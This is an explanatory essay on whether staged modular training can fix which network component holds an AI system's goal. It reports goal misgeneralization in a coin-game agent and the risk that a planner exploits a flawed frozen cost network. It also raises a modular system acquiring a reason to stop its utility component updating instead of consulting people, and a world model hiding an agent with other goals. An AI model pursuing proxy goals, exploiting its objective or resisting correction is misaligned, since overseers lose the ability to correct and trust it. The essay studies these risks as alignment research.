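# Can staged modular training guarantee which component acquires which objective?

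## What staged modular training is and what a guarantee would mean

Staged modular training builds a neural network from separate parts and trains them one after another, usually holding the finished parts fixed while the next one learns. Engineers mostly use it to save computation and to protect what earlier parts have learned. It could also help with AI safety. If one part learned only how the world behaves and another learned only what to aim for, people would know where the system's goal was and could inspect it or, as some have proposed, freeze it permanently. Whether training can guarantee this depends largely on what the guarantee covers. "Only this part changed", "only this part does the job" and "this part holds the goal" are separate claims, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the next.

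### How a network learns, and how to stop part of it learning

A neural network is a set of nested functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for a widely used programming library, describes training as a cycle. The network turns an input into a prediction (the forward pass). A formula, the loss, measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. The software then works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient for every weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. An optimiser then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

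Suppose the network has two parts, $f$ with weights $\theta$ and $g$ with weights $\phi$, so that $h = f_\theta(x)$ and $y = g_\phi(h)$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

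The term $\partial g/\partial h$ on the right means that whatever $f$ learns from this loss, it learns through $g$.

A component, or module, is any named part of a network with its own weights, such as a block of neurons, a small add-on, or a whole separate model. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines modularity more strictly, as a correspondence between the strongly interconnected parts of a system and the functions those parts perform. That correspondence is in doubt here, so the definition can't assume it. A label such as "world model" on a block of weights only records what its designers intended.

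Freezing a component means keeping its weights fixed while others train. If $f$ is frozen, the optimiser does not update $\theta$, and $g$ is trained on the outputs of the fixed $f$. Freezing $g$ does not stop $f$ from changing, because the gradient still passes back through $g$ to $f$. A PyTorch forum thread, *Trying to understand Optimizer and relation to requires_grad*, describes a case where engineers rely on this. One network generates fake images, and another with frozen early layers evaluates them. The generator can learn only if the gradient flows back through those frozen layers.

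Unlike freezing, a stop-gradient blocks the gradient. In JAX, another programming library, the operation returns its input unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Applying it to $h$ sets the right-hand gradient above to zero, so $f$ learns nothing from the loss, while $g$ still uses $h$ as before.

Adapters are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. An adapter layer transforms the output of a frozen layer, giving $f_\phi(f_\theta(x))$. LoRA, the common kind, instead adds a product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$. Pfeiffer and colleagues report that LoRA-type methods often update less than 0.5% of a model's weights.

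These tools all act on the backward signal and don't limit what a component passes forward. A frozen component still passes on everything it computes, including information nobody intended it to carry.

### Common staging patterns

The pattern most people meet first is a feature extractor followed by a classifier. In a guide for the Keras library, fchollet (2020), in *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, takes an image network with 20,861,480 weights, freezes all of them, puts a single new layer with 2,049 weights on top and trains that layer to tell cats from dogs. After two passes through the data it is right on about 97% of held-out pictures. (Concept bottleneck models are a relative of this pattern in which the extractor has to output concepts that people have named.)

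Large language models mostly follow a second pattern, in which developers train a base model and then an adapter. MAD-X (Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020) is a two-stage version. The first stage trains one adapter per language on plain text in that language, with the base model frozen. The second stage takes a language that has labelled examples, freezes its adapter, stacks a task adapter on it and trains only the task adapter. To use the task in another language, developers replace the first language adapter with the one for the new language. The swap works well enough to be useful, which is some evidence that the adapters divided language from task. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes work that freezes a model and trains a new module as having "the aim of localizing the task to the new module", and "aim" is accurate because this training does not guarantee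 localization.

The third pattern, training a world model and then a policy, matters most for questions about goals. A world model predicts what will happen next, and a policy picks actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a car-racing agent this way. They recorded 10,000 drives with random steering, trained a vision part to compress each frame, then a memory part to predict the next compressed frame, and finally a controller to drive. The controller had 867 weights, against nearly 4.8 million in the other two parts, and was the only part with access to the reward.

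Later systems do not always separate the components this cleanly. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, present Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. Its last stage is reinforcement learning with the main network frozen, so that only the small output layers for actions and for expected future reward change. But an intermediate stage has already tuned the main network to support predictions of actions and rewards for given tasks, so the frozen part is no longer purely a model of the world. The designers did restrict the forward flow of information, so that the parts of the network that predict the game take no input from the part that receives the task. They also note that anyone who unfreezes the main network in the last stage has to keep applying the earlier losses to preserve its functions. *ModularAgent*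 (2026) keeps the simpler scheme. It trains the world model and its associated components for 100,000 steps, then behaviour for 50,000, and updates only the behaviour module when adapting to a new task.

Freezing can also be temporary, in which case any guarantee it provides applies only to the stage in which it is in force. The Keras guide describes an optional last step that unfreezes the whole model and trains it at a low learning rate. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) freezes the main network only until the newly added output layers have reached a reasonable starting point.

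### Weights, functions and objectives

Weight confinement means that only the intended component's weights changed during a stage. Function confinement means that the system cannot perform a particular function without the intended component. Objective confinement means that the intended component determines the goal that guides the system's choices, including in situations unlike those in training.

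A driving system could have a predictor, which forecasts the next few camera frames, and a chooser, which turns the current frame and the forecast into steering. Engineers train the predictor on recorded drives, freeze it, and then train the chooser by reward. Weight confinement holds in the second stage because the predictor is frozen, so the reward can change only the chooser's weights.

Function confinement may still fail. The chooser receives the current frame as well as the forecast, and if it is large enough it can learn to anticipate bends by itself. Remove the predictor and the car stays on the road, so forecasting, which was supposed to belong to the predictor, now happens in both places. Ha and Schmidhuber's scores show that this is more than a logical possibility. Their full agent averaged 906 points. A controller trained without the memory part's output averaged 632, and giving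 that controller one extra layer raised it to 788, more than half of the lost ground. (These were separately trained controllers. They show what a controller can pick up when it has to, which is not proof that the one in the full agent had done so.)

Leakage can also happen in the other direction. If the recorded drives came from skilled drivers, good forecasts require predicting which way a skilled driver will turn. The chooser could then learn to copy the turn from the forecast, so much of the choosing would happen inside the predictor, even though its weights were never trained on reward.

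Now suppose function confinement holds. The chooser is tiny and only picks the action that maximizes one particular number in the predictor's output. The car can't steer without the chooser and steers randomly without the predictor, and neither part can do the other's job. Yet where the car heads depends on what that number measures, which was determined by the predictor's training. Perhaps it measured road ahead on the training tracks but measures any smooth grey surface elsewhere, so the car heads for a car park. With a different predictor, the same chooser steers toward something else. Objective confinement therefore fails, because the goal comes from the two parts together.

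Even if the intended component acquires a goal, it can be the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the reward model used in planning is systematically biased, a better predictor can make matters worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Testing the three claims

Weight confinement is easy to test by copying the weights before the stage and comparing them with the weights afterwards; the Keras guide includes the few lines of code. This comparison needs to include the running averages that batch-normalisation layers, common in image networks, keep of their inputs, because these can change during the forward pass without any gradient. The comparison also catches movement in weights whose gradients were set to zero, which is different from freezing them. According to PyTorch's documentation, the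 optimiser skips a weight that has no gradient but still takes a step for a weight whose gradient is zero, and that step can move the weight if the optimiser also applies weight decay (a steady pull towards zero).

The usual way to test a component's function is ablation, which means removing or zeroing the component and seeing which behaviour disappears. Other parts of a language model often appear to compensate for a deleted part, so the damage understates what that part was doing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 52 were already opposing those neurons in the intact model, and weakening the neurons' signal reduced that opposition. On this account,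 the deletion removes a signal and its opposition together, without triggering any new response to repair the damage. Zeroing a neuron also removed a different amount of signal from one prompt to the next, which makes a single ablation score hard to interpret.

One remedy is to ablate components in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes one component and then looks for others whose removal now matters more than before, which exposes backups that one-at-a-time deletion misses. Another is to swap components. If swapping in a different language adapter changes the language but not the task, that is better evidence about what the adapter does than the model breaking without it. Function confinement also requires that the rest of the model cannot do the job alone, and the stricter test of this is to train something new on what remains and measure how well it does the job.

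Objectives need a different kind of test, because two goals that lead to the same actions throughout training can't be told apart by behavior in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such situations never provides a signal against pursuing the proxy. A situation is distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy does badly by the true goal, so a test should observe what the system does in these situations.

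In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a video game where the reward was a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. This is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but the intended goal doesn't. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

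In their follow-up, the agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and whose estimates trained the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions against the end wall, so the experimenters made the wall permeable. The actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The two components had been trained together on one reward but had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have led to a wrong prediction of its behavior.

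The wall experiment also shows that one behavioural test may not identify an agent's objective. An agent that ignored the coin could have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall", and it took another purpose-built situation to separate them. With language models there are more alternatives to exclude. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI agents, warns that a suspicious action may come from a misunderstood instruction or an association learned in training, and that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They found that an agent crossing a grid had a coarse internal map of its own position and the target's, and they checked whether its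 moves fitted that map.

Even a perfect behavioural test would show what goal the system has but not which component contains it. Finding the component requires swapping parts and observing the system in situations where different goals would lead to different behaviour. One test is to train two choosers on different goals, attach each to the same predictor, and see whether behaviour follows the chooser. Another is to keep one chooser, change the predictor, and see whether the goal survives.

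### Guarantee and tendency

A guarantee here means a proof from stated assumptions, as opposed to a tendency measured in the systems that experimenters tried. A correctly implemented freeze guarantees that training changes only the unfrozen weights, though this is nearly trivial. *Staged Depth Training* (2026), which adds layers in stages to networks that solve physics equations, is unusually careful about how much follows from this guarantee. Freezing the earlier layers keeps the new layers' learning problem fixed in certain respects throughout a stage. The claim that freezing gives lower error rests on experiments, and the paper expressly disclaims any guarantee of convergence.

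Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee about goals and also report measurements. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their first theorem shows that, in ordinary training for average reward, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere still counts as near-optimal if distinguishing situations make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of training. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%, an agent that ignores the coin counts as near-optimal. The second theorem concerns training against an adversary that picks the situations where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is greatest. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on that measure is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for the true goal, under any later mix of the same situations.

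The results depend heavily on the assumptions that training can reach the distinguishing situations, that the reward is correct in them, and that the algorithm finds such a policy. In the experiments, the regret-based methods misgeneralized less often than the standard one, but they still sometimes did. Both theorems also treat the policy as a single object, so they concern which goal a system ends up pursuing, not which component holds it. A guarantee for staged modular training would have to cover both.

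There are four main views on whether such a guarantee is possible. The first is that training a component alone on its own task and then freezing it is enough, because the component has no opportunity to acquire another objective. The second is that the training data don't determine the division of labour, because many ways of sharing the work among the components fit the data equally well. The third is that the division is determined if the data and the architecture meet certain specifiable conditions. The fourth, represented by Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing, is that developers can decide where learning happens by steering the training signal from chosen data to a chosen component.

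## The view that separating and freezing components settles the matter

A component can learn only from the training signals that reach it. If developers train a predictor on recordings and freeze it before any reward arrives, the reward can't have shaped the predictor. On this view, that is enough to know which component acquired the goal. Most published alignment proposals built on the idea add further conditions that matter a great deal, but the core of the argument is correct.

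### What holds by construction

Some guarantees follow directly from the definitions. If nothing updates a component's weights (or its stored running averages), it computes the same function after the stage as before. If a loss can reach the weights only through a stop-gradient, its gradient for those weights is zero, whatever the loss is. If an adapter adds $BA$ to a frozen matrix $W$, deleting the adapter leaves exactly $W$. (This last guarantee requires storing the adapter separately. Anyone who merges the two and later subtracts $BA$ may get small rounding errors.)

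Together these support a stronger conclusion than "the weights didn't move". Suppose a first stage trains weights $\theta$ on data $D_1$ with loss $L_1$ and random seed $s_1$, and a second stage freezes them and trains weights $\phi$ on data $D_2$ with reward $R$ and seed $s_2$:

$$\theta^* = A_1(D_1, L_1, s_1), \qquad \phi^* = A_2(\theta^*, D_2, R, s_2).$$

$R$ does not appear in the first equation. Suppose engineers finish a car's predictor and only then toss a coin to decide whether to reward left turns or right turns. The predictor can't contain the result of the toss, so if the finished car prefers left, whatever makes it prefer left over right must be in the chooser. This guarantee covers something goal-like and holds for networks of any size.

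But it covers only information that was missing from the first stage. That stage's data usually contain some evidence of what people want, as the recordings of skilled drivers do.

### Gradient isolation at scale

A practical worry is that isolation costs too much. Ordinary training sends one gradient through the whole network, which coordinates all its parts, and a network without that coordination might be much worse. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, tested this on language models with 340 million to 2 billion weights. They split each model into two or four modules and put a stop-gradient (written sg) at every boundary. Each module before the last learns through a small temporary head $a_k$, which tries to predict the next token, roughly the next word, from that module's output:

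$$h_k = f_k(\mathrm{sg}(h_{k-1})), \qquad \ell_k = L\big(\tau_k\,\mathrm{sg}(\bar W)\,a_k(h_k),\; y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct token and $\tau_k$ is a learned scaling factor. $\bar W$ is a read-only copy, one training step old, of the matrix that turns the final module's internal state into a score for each possible token.

Gradient isolation is practical at the scale tested. After training on 15 billion tokens, the models came within one percentage point of ordinarily trained models in average accuracy on six tasks, though they were somewhat worse at predicting text. At 2 billion weights, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 3.1% higher with two modules and 6.1% higher with four. Both gaps were smaller than at 340 million weights. The heads added 11–13% to the computation per token in the two-module versions.

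SOLO isolates gradients more completely than it isolates information. The shared matrix is "still a backward channel", as Yin and colleagues put it, because it changes whenever the final module learns. Giving each head its own matrix closes that channel, but it lowered average accuracy from 45.4% to 43.8% in the two-module model with 1.3 billion weights. Ordinary training reached 45.9%.

The modules don't divide the work either, since they all learn to predict the same thing. In the four-module version of that model, the first module and its head predict text about as well as a complete 340-million-weight model trained in the ordinary way. SOLO is therefore a clear example of modules with isolated gradients but no separate functions, though this isn't a flaw in a method meant to make training efficient.

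### Freezing an agent's goals

A project that began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, sketched the most direct use of freezing for alignment. Developers would first train an agent while it was still too weak to do real harm or trick its trainers, correcting its goals by trial and error. They would then find the weights that encode those goals, freeze them, and train the rest of the system to superhuman ability. They would also have to design this second phase so that the system always did better by using the frozen goals than by developing new ones.

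The project's members therefore never claimed that freezing was sufficient. They strongly doubted that the plan would work at all, and offered it to illustrate why research on modularity might be useful.

The plan also requires goals to occupy a separable set of weights. One idea for achieving this was to train an agent in a small two-dimensional world, varying its objective while keeping the navigation skills it needed the same. Earlier researchers, working on similar reasoning, had reported that tiny evolved networks became modular when their task kept switching, but the project mostly failed to replicate that result.

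Even defining the right kind of variation was difficult. The project called a change from one loss to another modular if some network does well on the first, another does well on the second, and the two share all their weights outside a single submodule. A reader pointed out that networks often need only about 10% of their weights. Any two losses would then qualify, even if the two networks did entirely different things, because one could replace the 10% in use and leave the rest unchanged. The reply conceded the point.

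Another reader asked why goals that were already good would need freezing, since a well-aligned agent should stay aligned under further training. The answer was that an agent might stay aligned if it understood gradient descent and its own weights. But the plan starts with an agent too weak to trick its trainers, and such an agent is probably also too weak to protect its values from later training.

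Developers could also freeze the wrong component. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, has argued that the value function, which scores plans and so drives decisions, lies outside the world model. In the brain, he places the world model in the cortex and the value function in the striatum. A person's world model may come to include a model of their own value function, but that model is not the value function itself, just as a mental picture of an arm is not an arm. Byrnes was answering someone who treated values as a variable inside the world model and asked how training would connect decisions to that variable rather than to another. That person partly agreed, conceding that people sometimes knowingly act against their values, so something else must be driving their choices from moment to moment. If Byrnes is right, developers who search for a network's representation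 of its own goals could freeze that representation and leave the value function free to change.

### Building the world model first

Other proposals replace the old policy. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, argues that being able to read an AI's world model perfectly would be enough for robust alignment, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. One option in the post is to keep only the interpreted world model and train a new policy on top of it, aimed at a concept found in the model, such as faithfully following instructions. The advantage over fine-tuning the original system is that any goals the old policy had formed would be gone.

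This claim depends more on interpretation than on separation. It also assumes that a model keeps its knowledge of the world in one module that developers can extract. Ruthenis calls the evidence for that mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model described the tower as being there, but it didn't mention the tower when talking about Rome. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should have mentioned it. Ruthenis suspects this is partly because researchers have failed to find the unified world model and partly because current systems are too weak to need one. Both explanations are possible, but under either one, developers don't yet have a module to extract.

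One critic of the post objected that two agents with the same concepts and different purposes would behave differently. Ruthenis agreed and said the proposal relies on this, because knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make an agent want paperclips, so developers can reuse the knowledge and supply the goal themselves. I find a different objection from the discussion harder to answer. An AI can model the same world in many ways, and its training affects which concepts it represents well, so finding a good target may require controlling how the world model learns.

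*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Jeremy Gillen and two co-authors, 2022) describes a more detailed design. Developers would train a world model only to predict observations. Other procedures would then search it for a particular human, the operator, and infer what that person values. Once the inferred utility function was good enough, developers would attach a hand-written search procedure that picks the actions whose predicted results score highest.

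The inference depends on a measure of intelligence. A policy $\pi$ is intelligent with respect to a utility function $U$ if a randomly drawn policy $\pi'$ rarely does as well:

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[\mathbb{E}\,U(\pi') \ge \mathbb{E}\,U(\pi)\big].$$

The proposal weights each candidate utility function $U$ roughly by $2^{-K(U)} \cdot 2^{\,g(\pi \mid U)}$, where $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $U$. It therefore favours simple goals that the operator's behaviour serves unusually well. Gillen and co-authors claim that this would specify the right goal if the procedure has correctly located the operator in the world model and inferred an accurate utility function. Locating the operator requires listing the computations happening inside a neural network, which they didn't know how to do.

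A reader of the proposal noticed that separation also creates a problem. Suppose the system is 60% confident that people want a drastic and irreversible change. If its objective is what people really want, it should ask them, because the answer could change its plan. If its objective is whatever a separate utility component currently outputs, asking is much less useful, and the system may even have a reason to stop that component from updating.

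The risks listed in the proposal undermine the simple version of the separation view. The search uses learned shortcuts to save time, and those could develop goals. The world model has to represent agents to predict them, so it might become an agent that predicts well only while that serves some other goal. By the end of the post, Gillen had come to see such inner misalignment as the main problem with the approach rather than a side issue. Another co-author had expected the modular design to make alignment significantly easier and still thought it might help, but less than expected.

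### A hard-wired cost

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes fixing an agent's goal from the start. The agent has separate modules for perception, prediction, action and cost. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and can't be trained, measures the agent's immediate discomfort. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent acts to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

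The paper claims that the design of the intrinsic cost determines the nature of the agent's behaviour, and that the intrinsic cost module must be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". LeCun has kept to this general approach. In 2025, TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quoted his call to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only towards the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that these guardrails range from empathy to rules such as not running people over. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation published by LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun still separates the world model from both the target state that someone specifies and the search for actions that reach it.

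Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts the architecture for the sake of argument and asks what to put in the cost module. Suppose people rate video frames for whether anyone nearby seems happy or in pain, and developers train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. The network still has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and freezing preserves its errors on them. An agent that searches for low cost will tend to find the scenes that the network scores wrongly, such as a film with odd textures that scores as extreme human joy.

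The critic creates a second, similar problem. When the agent considers an untried plan, it relies on the critic's estimate of the future cost, which the critic learned to make from past situations. The agent can therefore choose a plan because the critic misjudges it, even if the intrinsic cost is flawless. In LeCun's design, the immutable intrinsic cost defines the goal, but the trained critic strongly influences which plans the agent pursues.

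A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that the intrinsic cost would probably read the world model's internal variables rather than raw video. That might help with strange textures, but Byrnes replied that those variables keep changing as the world model learns. If the world model encodes a scene $x$ as $z = e_\psi(x)$ and the frozen cost is $C(z)$, then the agent's cost for that scene is

$$C(e_\psi(x)),$$

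which can change whenever $\psi$ does. One response in the thread was to slow the world model down too. Its high-level concepts might have to stay nearly fixed for five years at a time, so that the cost module and the people supervising it could keep up. (The same commenter developed other changes to the design in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023).) This could work, but the guarantee would then depend on freezing, or nearly freezing, much more than the goal.

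### From fixed weights to a fixed role

How much these problems matter depends partly on how far trained components stray from their labels. In the discussion of LeCun's design, Byrnes said it matters that the world model and the value function are two separate data structures, and that people know where each is in memory and how training updates it, even if each is a mess of a trillion numbers. Another commenter found the labels confusing, because the actor and the critic would both very likely develop their own specialised world models and planning abilities, and values could leak into the world model. This commenter thought people should ignore the labels and focus on the architecture and training. Byrnes replied that using names like "function #5829" instead wouldn't change the argument about the danger, but would make it more annoying to state.

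Byrnes also thinks a full planner is quite unlikely to form inside such a system's world model, and that developers could mitigate the risk, though this depends on the details of the system. Gillen and co-authors were more worried. They were unsure how likely the risk was, and saw no plausible way to remove it by limiting the world model's capacity. Neither side offered a proof or an experiment. But Byrnes's main fear doesn't depend on a hidden planner. The world model, critic and planner could each do their labelled job, and the system could still pursue something terrible because its cost function was wrong.

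Even if the frozen component contains the right goal, freezing its weights doesn't fix its role, which depends on what the rest of the system does with its output. If a frozen component gives good outcomes high scores, a trainable planner that reads the scores could learn to seek low ones. That would reverse the system's goal without changing the frozen weights. A planner with its own access to the input could also learn to ignore the scores. The same applies to a frozen world model. In a discussion of game-playing networks, one commenter noted that hard-wiring a world model doesn't make the finished system use it if rules of thumb that take less computation win just as often.

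Hand-written search removes part of this problem. In the designs of LeCun and of Gillen and co-authors, the code can specify that the search prefers lower cost or higher utility, so training can't reverse that preference. This is a good reason to prefer these designs to one in which a trained planner is given a frozen goal. The guarantee weakens when a learned critic or learned shortcut determines which plans the search considers or how it scores them.

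A proof that freezing settles the matter would have to show that, throughout later training, the frozen component's inputs keep their meaning and its output keeps control of the system's choices. The AI Safety Camp project explicitly required something close to the second condition, but had no method for meeting it.

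## The view that training data leave the division of labour undetermined

Freezing preserves whatever a component has learned, so its usefulness depends on what the component learned beforehand. According to the second view, training data usually don't determine what each component learns, because many divisions of the work produce the same loss when the loss measures only outputs. The algebra behind this is elementary and correct. The dispute is over how much ambiguity remains once engineers add labels for each stage, choose an architecture and run a particular training method.

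### Many divisions, one output

Suppose a system computes $y = h(g(x))$, with $g$ as the first component and $h$ as the second. Take any invertible transformation $T$, meaning one that some other transformation $T^{-1}$ undoes. Then

$$(h \circ T^{-1}) \circ (T \circ g) = h \circ g.$$

The new first component computes what the old one did and then applies $T$. The new second component reverses $T$ and then computes what the old second component did. The whole system gives the same output as before for every input, including inputs that never appeared in training, so any loss on the final output is the same for both versions.

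In the simplest case the target is $y = 6x$ and the system is $y = b(ax)$, with one weight in each component. Every pair with $ab = 6$ fits perfectly, including $(a, b) = (2, 3)$, $(-1, -6)$ and $(6, 1)$. In the last pair the first component does all the multiplication and the second passes the result along unchanged. The data therefore leave undetermined both which component does the multiplication and the units of the value passed between them. Similarly, in larger systems, if $h$ is invertible, choosing $T = h$ moves the whole computation into the first component.

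Someone who only ever runs the complete system can ignore this. It matters to anyone who reads the intermediate value or swaps components. Combine the first component of $(2, 3)$ with the second component of $(-1, -6)$ and the system computes $-12x$, which has the wrong sign and twice the right size. Plans to inspect a goal component, or to freeze it and reuse it elsewhere, assume that the numbers passing between components have a known meaning. (A related ambiguity arises when people try to split an agent's behaviour into a planner and a goal.)

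The components must also be able to compute $T \circ g$ and $h \circ T^{-1}$. If the second component could only double or triple its input, just two divisions would remain, with $a = 3$ or $a = 2$. Architecture can therefore remove some of the ambiguity before training starts.

### What a label for one stage removes

If engineers instead train in stages, they first supply a label for the intermediate value, $2x$. Training gives $a = 2$, and they freeze it. In the second stage, $2b$ must equal 6, so $b$ can only be 3.

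The solution is unique mainly because of the label. Training both components at once on the label and the final target would have the same unique solution. Freezing $a$ without a label would also make $b$ unique, but $b$ would depend on the value $a$ happened to have when it was frozen. If $a$ were 0.5, $b$ would become 12. Staging also protects the accuracy of the intermediate value. With noisy data, joint training can reduce that accuracy to improve the final output, and freezing the first component prevents this.

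Suppose instead that the first component outputs two numbers, $(2x, x)$, and the label covers only the first. The second component now has two weights and computes $y = b_1 \cdot 2x + b_2 \cdot x$. Every pair with

$$2b_1 + b_2 = 6$$

fits, so the ambiguity has returned, even though the first component satisfies its label perfectly and the freeze works. The pair $(3, 0)$ uses only the labelled number. The pair $(0, 6)$ ignores it entirely, so engineers could delete the labelled output without changing the system's behaviour.

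This version is more dangerous than the first, because the solutions agree only while the second number is half the first. If the frozen component outputs $(4, 5)$ in a new situation, the pair $(3, 0)$ gives 12, $(0, 6)$ gives 30, and $(2, 2)$ gives 18. Similarly, in the video game Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

Staging therefore removes exactly the ambiguity that its stage-specific labels cover. To remove all of it, the labels would have to fix every number the first component passes forward, and the training data would have to include cases where those numbers vary separately. World models rarely come close to meeting these conditions. In Ha and Schmidhuber's car racer, the controller received the memory component's internal state, and no label specified what any number in that state should mean.

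Engineers can sometimes detect the problem before training by checking the inputs. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026), which studies networks used to find interactions between variables, proves that if the inputs occupy too few dimensions, no amount of optimisation can identify a decomposition that those inputs don't distinguish from others. In the example above, an engineer could plot the frozen component's outputs, see that they all fall on one line, and know that the second stage can't determine $b_1$ and $b_2$ separately.

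*Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) proves that neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model can settle a question whose answer differs between two possible worlds that produce identical evidence. Any method will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, and the only remedy is to change the evidence it receives. This is a worst-case bound, however. If one world is much more common, a method that always guesses that world will usually be right. Much of the case for optimism about neural networks is a hope that their built-in biases similarly favour the more common world.

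### The ambiguity inside real networks

The same change is possible in a layer of an ordinary network. Suppose a layer outputs $Z$ and the next one begins by computing $AZ + b$. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) points out that replacing $Z$ with $QZ$ and $A$ with $AQ^{-1}$ leaves the network's output unchanged for any invertible matrix $Q$.

In transformers, the networks behind large language models, layers communicate through a shared vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that engineers can rotate this vector arbitrarily throughout the model, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a functionally equivalent model. If the model uses LayerNorm, a common normalisation step, they must first move part of that step into neighbouring layers. *Output-aware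 Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which singles out one direction. Moving this subtraction into the neighbouring layers makes the rotation possible.

Architecture narrows the options. An arbitrary $T$ can't pass through a neuron's nonlinear function, so in plain multilayer networks one can usually only reorder neurons and rescale each one. Attention heads, which move information between words in a transformer, are less constrained. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) notes that each head allows any invertible transformation of its output. For a multi-head attention layer, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that a known group of such changes accounts for all the ambiguity, except at a negligible set of weight settings. Whether anything similar holds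 for deep networks of nonlinear attention layers is an open problem.

Training runs seem to differ in what the data leave undetermined. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared transformers that started from different random weights, from a two-layer model up to Pythia-70m, a small language model. It proposes that such models compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If so, a tool built for one model, such as a vector that steers its behaviour, works on another only to the extent that it lies along directions the rotation leaves unchanged. Shared input and output weights fix some directions, but every direction can rotate if the models share neither. This is a hypothesis based on small models, but it suggests that people who want interchangeable components should train them all against the same frozen input and output layers.

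### Two impossibility results

Labelling intermediate values takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for an easier way to determine these values. One candidate is to require the numbers in the intermediate representation to be statistically independent, assuming that the real causes behind the data are independent too.

This works well in the linear case. Independent component analysis is a method for recovering hidden sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones in one room. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, writes the mixture as $X = AZ + \mu$, where $Z$ holds the sources. $X$ stays the same if we rescale, reorder or shift the sources and adjust $A$ and $\mu$ to compensate. Under suitable assumptions these are the only ambiguities. The important exception is Gaussian (bell-curve) sources. Independent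 Gaussian sources with equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation, so we can't tell from the data which rotation is the true one.

Once the mixing can be nonlinear, the exception becomes the rule. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if nothing restricts the mixing function, infinitely many solutions always exist. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, set out the construction. Take two recorded mixtures, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and define

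$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid y_1).$$

The first number, $y_1$, is the rank of $x_1$ among all its possible values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second, $y_2$, is the rank of $x_2$ among the cases that share that value of $x_1$. Whatever $y_1$ is, $y_2$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two are independent. But $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, which is a mixture, so the procedure in effect amounts to treating one microphone's recording as a voice. Applying a linear transformation to the mixtures first generally gives a different pair of independent numbers, with no simple relation to the original pair.

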